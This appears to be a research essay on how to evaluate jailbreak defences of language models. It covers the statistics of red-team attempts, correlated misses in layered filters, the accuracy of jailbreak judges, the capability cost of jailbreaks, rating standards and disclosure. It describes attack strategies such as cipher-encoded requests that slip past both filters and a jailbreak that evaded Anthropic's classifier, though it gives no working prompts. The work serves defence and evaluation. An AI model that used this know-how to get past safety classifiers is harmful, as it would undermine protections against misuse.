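Suppose that testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the calculation behind FAR.AI's limit of 3 in 1,000 gives an upper limit of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

If 300 attacks drawn at random from a set all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for that set is below about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to attacks outside the set. For example, if the tester tried only adversarial suffixes, the success rate of harmful requests written as poems could still be higher.

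The attempts may also not be independent. If the tester tried 10 prompt templates on 30 requests each, the sample contains 300 attempts but only 10 templates. If a share $u$ of all such templates worked, the chance of picking 10 that don't would be $(1-u)^{10}$, which is 5% when $u$ is about 26%. So even if all 10 templates failed, about a quarter of similar templates could still work.

Each of an adaptive attacker's attempts depends on the results of the last, so the attempts are not random draws. It makes more sense to count a tester's whole campaign as one trial. If ten equally skilled testers each use up the budget and fail, then by the same calculation an eleventh might still have up to a 26% chance of succeeding.

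Even a 1% success rate is of little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{k}$$

which is 63% after 100 tries and over 99% after 500. The perfect score on 300 attempts is therefore compatible with an attacker who almost certainly gets through within 500. To be 95% confident that 500 tries would succeed at most 5% of the time, a tester would need about 29,000 attempts without a success.

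Real attack attempts are rarely fully independent, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Testers should therefore measure the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating the later rates from the single-attempt rate.

The third calculation concerns layers. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 0.25% get past both. In general, though,

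$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

and the last term equals 5% only if the filters' errors are independent. Suppose that 10% of the test attacks are written in code, and that each filter misses half of those and catches everything else. Each filter still misses 5% overall. Even if their errors on the coded attacks are independent of each other, both filters miss a quarter of them. That is 2.5% of all attacks, ten times the simple estimate. An attacker who notices the pattern will send only coded requests and get past both filters 25% of the time.

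A developer using layered safeguards should attack the complete system and count how often all the layers fail together, because an attacker looks for an input that defeats every layer. Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine, but this comparison fits accidents better than attacks. Switching off one layer at a time is still useful for finding out what each contributes.

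### Judges that mislead

All of these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a success. Souly and colleagues describe an earlier study that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce it, the model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to help.

To find out how common this problem was, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, covering 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores based on matching refusal phrases were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, and scores from a common method that uses GPT-4 as judge were 0.21 higher. Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreak methods so differently from people (a rank correlation of −0.39) that the ones it scored highest tended to be among the worst. A researcher who used it to improve an attack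 might well have made the attack less useful.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. With each item scaled from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

This was only 0.01 too high on average. The HarmBench classifier did about as well.

Two years later, in *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both on a harder set. They collected GPT-4o mini's answers to 11 kinds of jailbreak, removed those containing obvious refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Only 73 (22%) gave a complete answer to the original question. The table shows how well several judges did on these answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were successes, and recall is the share of successes that the judge flagged. The first column of figures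 is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge | Success rate it would report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases plus Llama Guard | 0% | – | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 69% | 26% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 93% | 95% |
| HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier | 35% | 53% | 85% |
| Instructions from the past-tense study | 42% | 40% | 75% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 24% | 99% |

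The measured success rate for the same answers ranges from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. The judge that gave 0% flagged nothing, but it was still 78% accurate because 78% of the answers were failed attacks. If a paper reports only its judge's accuracy, readers may therefore not be able to tell that the judge is useless.

StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier look much worse here than in the 2024 study, mainly because that study included plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The judge from the past-tense study ran on GPT-4o mini here and on GPT-4 originally, so its 40% precision doesn't carry over directly to the 2024 results. That low precision is still a reason to give more weight to the stricter Llama-3 judge's lower figures.

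JailMeter first splits an answer into pieces and keeps only those relevant to the question, so that role play and other padding don't affect the judge model's decision. Its lead over the other judges is probably exaggerated, because Huang and colleagues wrote the labelling rule, built the test set and designed JailMeter to apply the same rule, whereas some of the other judges check for any breach of a safety policy. Under their rule, an answer that leaves out one step of a dangerous procedure may count as a failed attack, although an attacker could ask for that step separately. They also labelled only the last turn of each conversation. Clymer and colleagues let testers assemble an answer from any number of conversations, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

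A tester can limit the effect of a judge's errors by having people label a random sample of answers for each model and type of attack, then publishing how often the judge misses jailbreaks and how often it flags failed attempts. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. With a judge like that, 300 attempts without a flagged success would put the upper limit on the attack's success rate at about 1.3%, instead of the 1% calculated earlier. The judge also wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures, so 300 failed attempts would produce about seven false successes, which someone has to read before anybody announces a jailbreak.

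### What a success is worth

A jailbroken model may comply and still give bad advice. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that got past safety training tended to make models less capable, which helps to explain why judges that looked only for refusals overrated jailbreaks. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. According to Huang and colleagues, Nikolić's team trained models to refuse questions in subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, and tested whether jailbreaks recovered the correct answers.

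*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), from a team at Anthropic, reports that the capability a model loses when jailbroken shrinks as models improve. This gives developers less reason to discount complicated jailbreaks. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave them five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as an attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

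Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and part of the explanation is that a stronger model can read ciphers that a weaker one can't. Performance fell more with longer jailbreaks and on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it fell by 12.0% on the set that depended most on recall and by 21.8% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA.

An attacker can choose the best of the 28 jailbreaks, so the performance lost with that one matters more than the average loss. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on 25 harmful biology requests, and 92% to 100% of them, depending on the model, got past the exchange classifier that Anthropic was then using. Prompts that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't make the model any less capable. This makes AISI's result more worrying, because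 the attacker didn't have to give up useful answers to get past the classifier.

Other evidence on whether jailbreaks reduce a model's performance is mixed. In a preliminary Anthropic test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. But OpenAI's best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's score on long cybersecurity tasks. The results may differ because Anthropic's figure is an average over several jailbreaks, while OpenAI's is for its best one.

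Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic models, and multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a model would write a correct laboratory procedure from start to finish. Still, they give sound advice that developers should not count on a jailbreak making the model much less capable. A tester can check whether it does by applying each successful jailbreak to harmless tasks about as difficult as the dangerous ones, then comparing the results with those of an unguarded model.

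### Three published standards

AISI, FAR.AI and the Frontier Model Forum have each published work a developer could use to organise an adaptive evaluation. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| | AISI's principles | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard 1.0 | The Forum's draft rating framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A developer's whole case for its safeguards | One model's resistance to common techniques | One jailbreak |
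| Threats | Any misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber | Cyber |
| Attacks | Red-teaming, automated attacks and fixed tests | Fixed attacks only | Any that someone has found |
| Result | A written justification | Meets the standard or doesn't | A rating from low to critical |

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. Clymer and colleagues built their plan on these steps. AISI recommends having outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary. Because the developer sets its own requirement, it could follow every step and still set that requirement too low, though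 outside reviewers could at least see what it was.

FAR.AI's standard leaves less for the developer to decide. It requires safeguards good enough that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets operational help, where "reliably" means on 75% of requests. Timm and colleagues say that a developer whose model fails the standard has neglected defences that others already use, but that passing doesn't make a model secure. The standard is therefore a good first screen, but it can't replace an adaptive test because version 1.0 uses only fixed attacks. It also sets no limit on false positives, so a model could meet it by refusing most questions about chemistry.

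The Forum's draft is for use after someone has found a jailbreak. The draft gives four scores from 0 to 3, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
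| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the severity of the jailbreak, and the other two factors make up its likelihood. Capability gain counts most and limits how much the other three can change the final rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

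These scores would have helped to organise the argument over Fable 5 but would not have settled it, because the score for capability gain would have depended on how much further Amazon's technique could go, and nobody has published a test of that.

The baseline for capability gain also moves as other models and tools improve. A jailbreak's rating can fall without anyone fixing it if a badly protected competitor starts offering the same help. The lower rating makes sense for deciding what to patch first, but it doesn't mean the world has become safer. A rating can rise just as fast when a jailbreak becomes easier to discover. AISI's jailbreaks of Sol might score low on ease of discovery because the testers had special access, but that score would rise if somebody posted one online.

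Anthropic published its own early draft of a severity framework in July, after the Fable 5 suspension, and Tom's Hardware notes that the two are strikingly similar. A common scale is useful, but companies that rate jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to rate them low. The ratings would be easier to trust if an outside body assigned or at least checked them.

### Objections

One objection is that the test never ends. An attacker can always try something else, so a developer that keeps looking for the last jailbreak would never release anything. This is correct if the aim is to prove that no jailbreak exists. Clymer and colleagues ask how much time the safeguards cost an attacker instead. Let $r$ be the number of requests that the attacker needs answered, $Q$ the number per day that they could use with an unguarded model, and $E(r)$ the extra time that it takes to get past the safeguards.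 Their model assumes that

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the whole project succeeds after a given time. With invented numbers, a project that needs 100 answers at five a day takes 20 days without safeguards. If testers need 60 days to get those answers out of the guarded model, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 80 days. Experts then estimate how many people would carry on for 80 days instead of 20. The developer can stop the first round when the testers have used up the stated budget and the estimated risk is below its limit.

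The experts' estimates are the weak point because nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. $E(r)$ can also drop sharply and suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so a pre-launch result doesn't stay valid for long.

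Cost is a reasonable objection to adaptive evaluation. A university group can't recruit hundreds of attackers or test a company's bans, and requiring such tests for every defence would leave the field to large companies. But a small team can do more than most did before 2025. Souly and colleagues could run and judge a dozen jailbreaks on their 313 prompts for less than a dollar. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate JailMeter, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of the answers. A team can save more money by trying attacks on a few requests before running the full set, as FAR.AI did. It can also release its defence so that others can attack it, as SecPO's designers did. The team should claim only what it tested, for instance that two kinds of search failed within 1,000 queries.

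The last objection is that publishing attacks helps attackers, and sometimes it does. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and sent a full version to the companies first. Governments, developers and established researchers can request it. This approach seems about right when a company can fix the problem. Delaying publication helps less with an open-weight model, since nobody can patch the copies already downloaded. Secrecy also makes results harder to check, as with Icaro Lab's unpublished prompts.

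Many researchers never get to make this choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem and an interest in how companies treat people who report jailbreaks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI see bug bounties as a useful way to find such flaws, much as vulnerability reports are for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A tester who has a safe way to report jailbreaks can share the working prompts privately and publish the type of attack, the budget, the success rate and the judge's errors.
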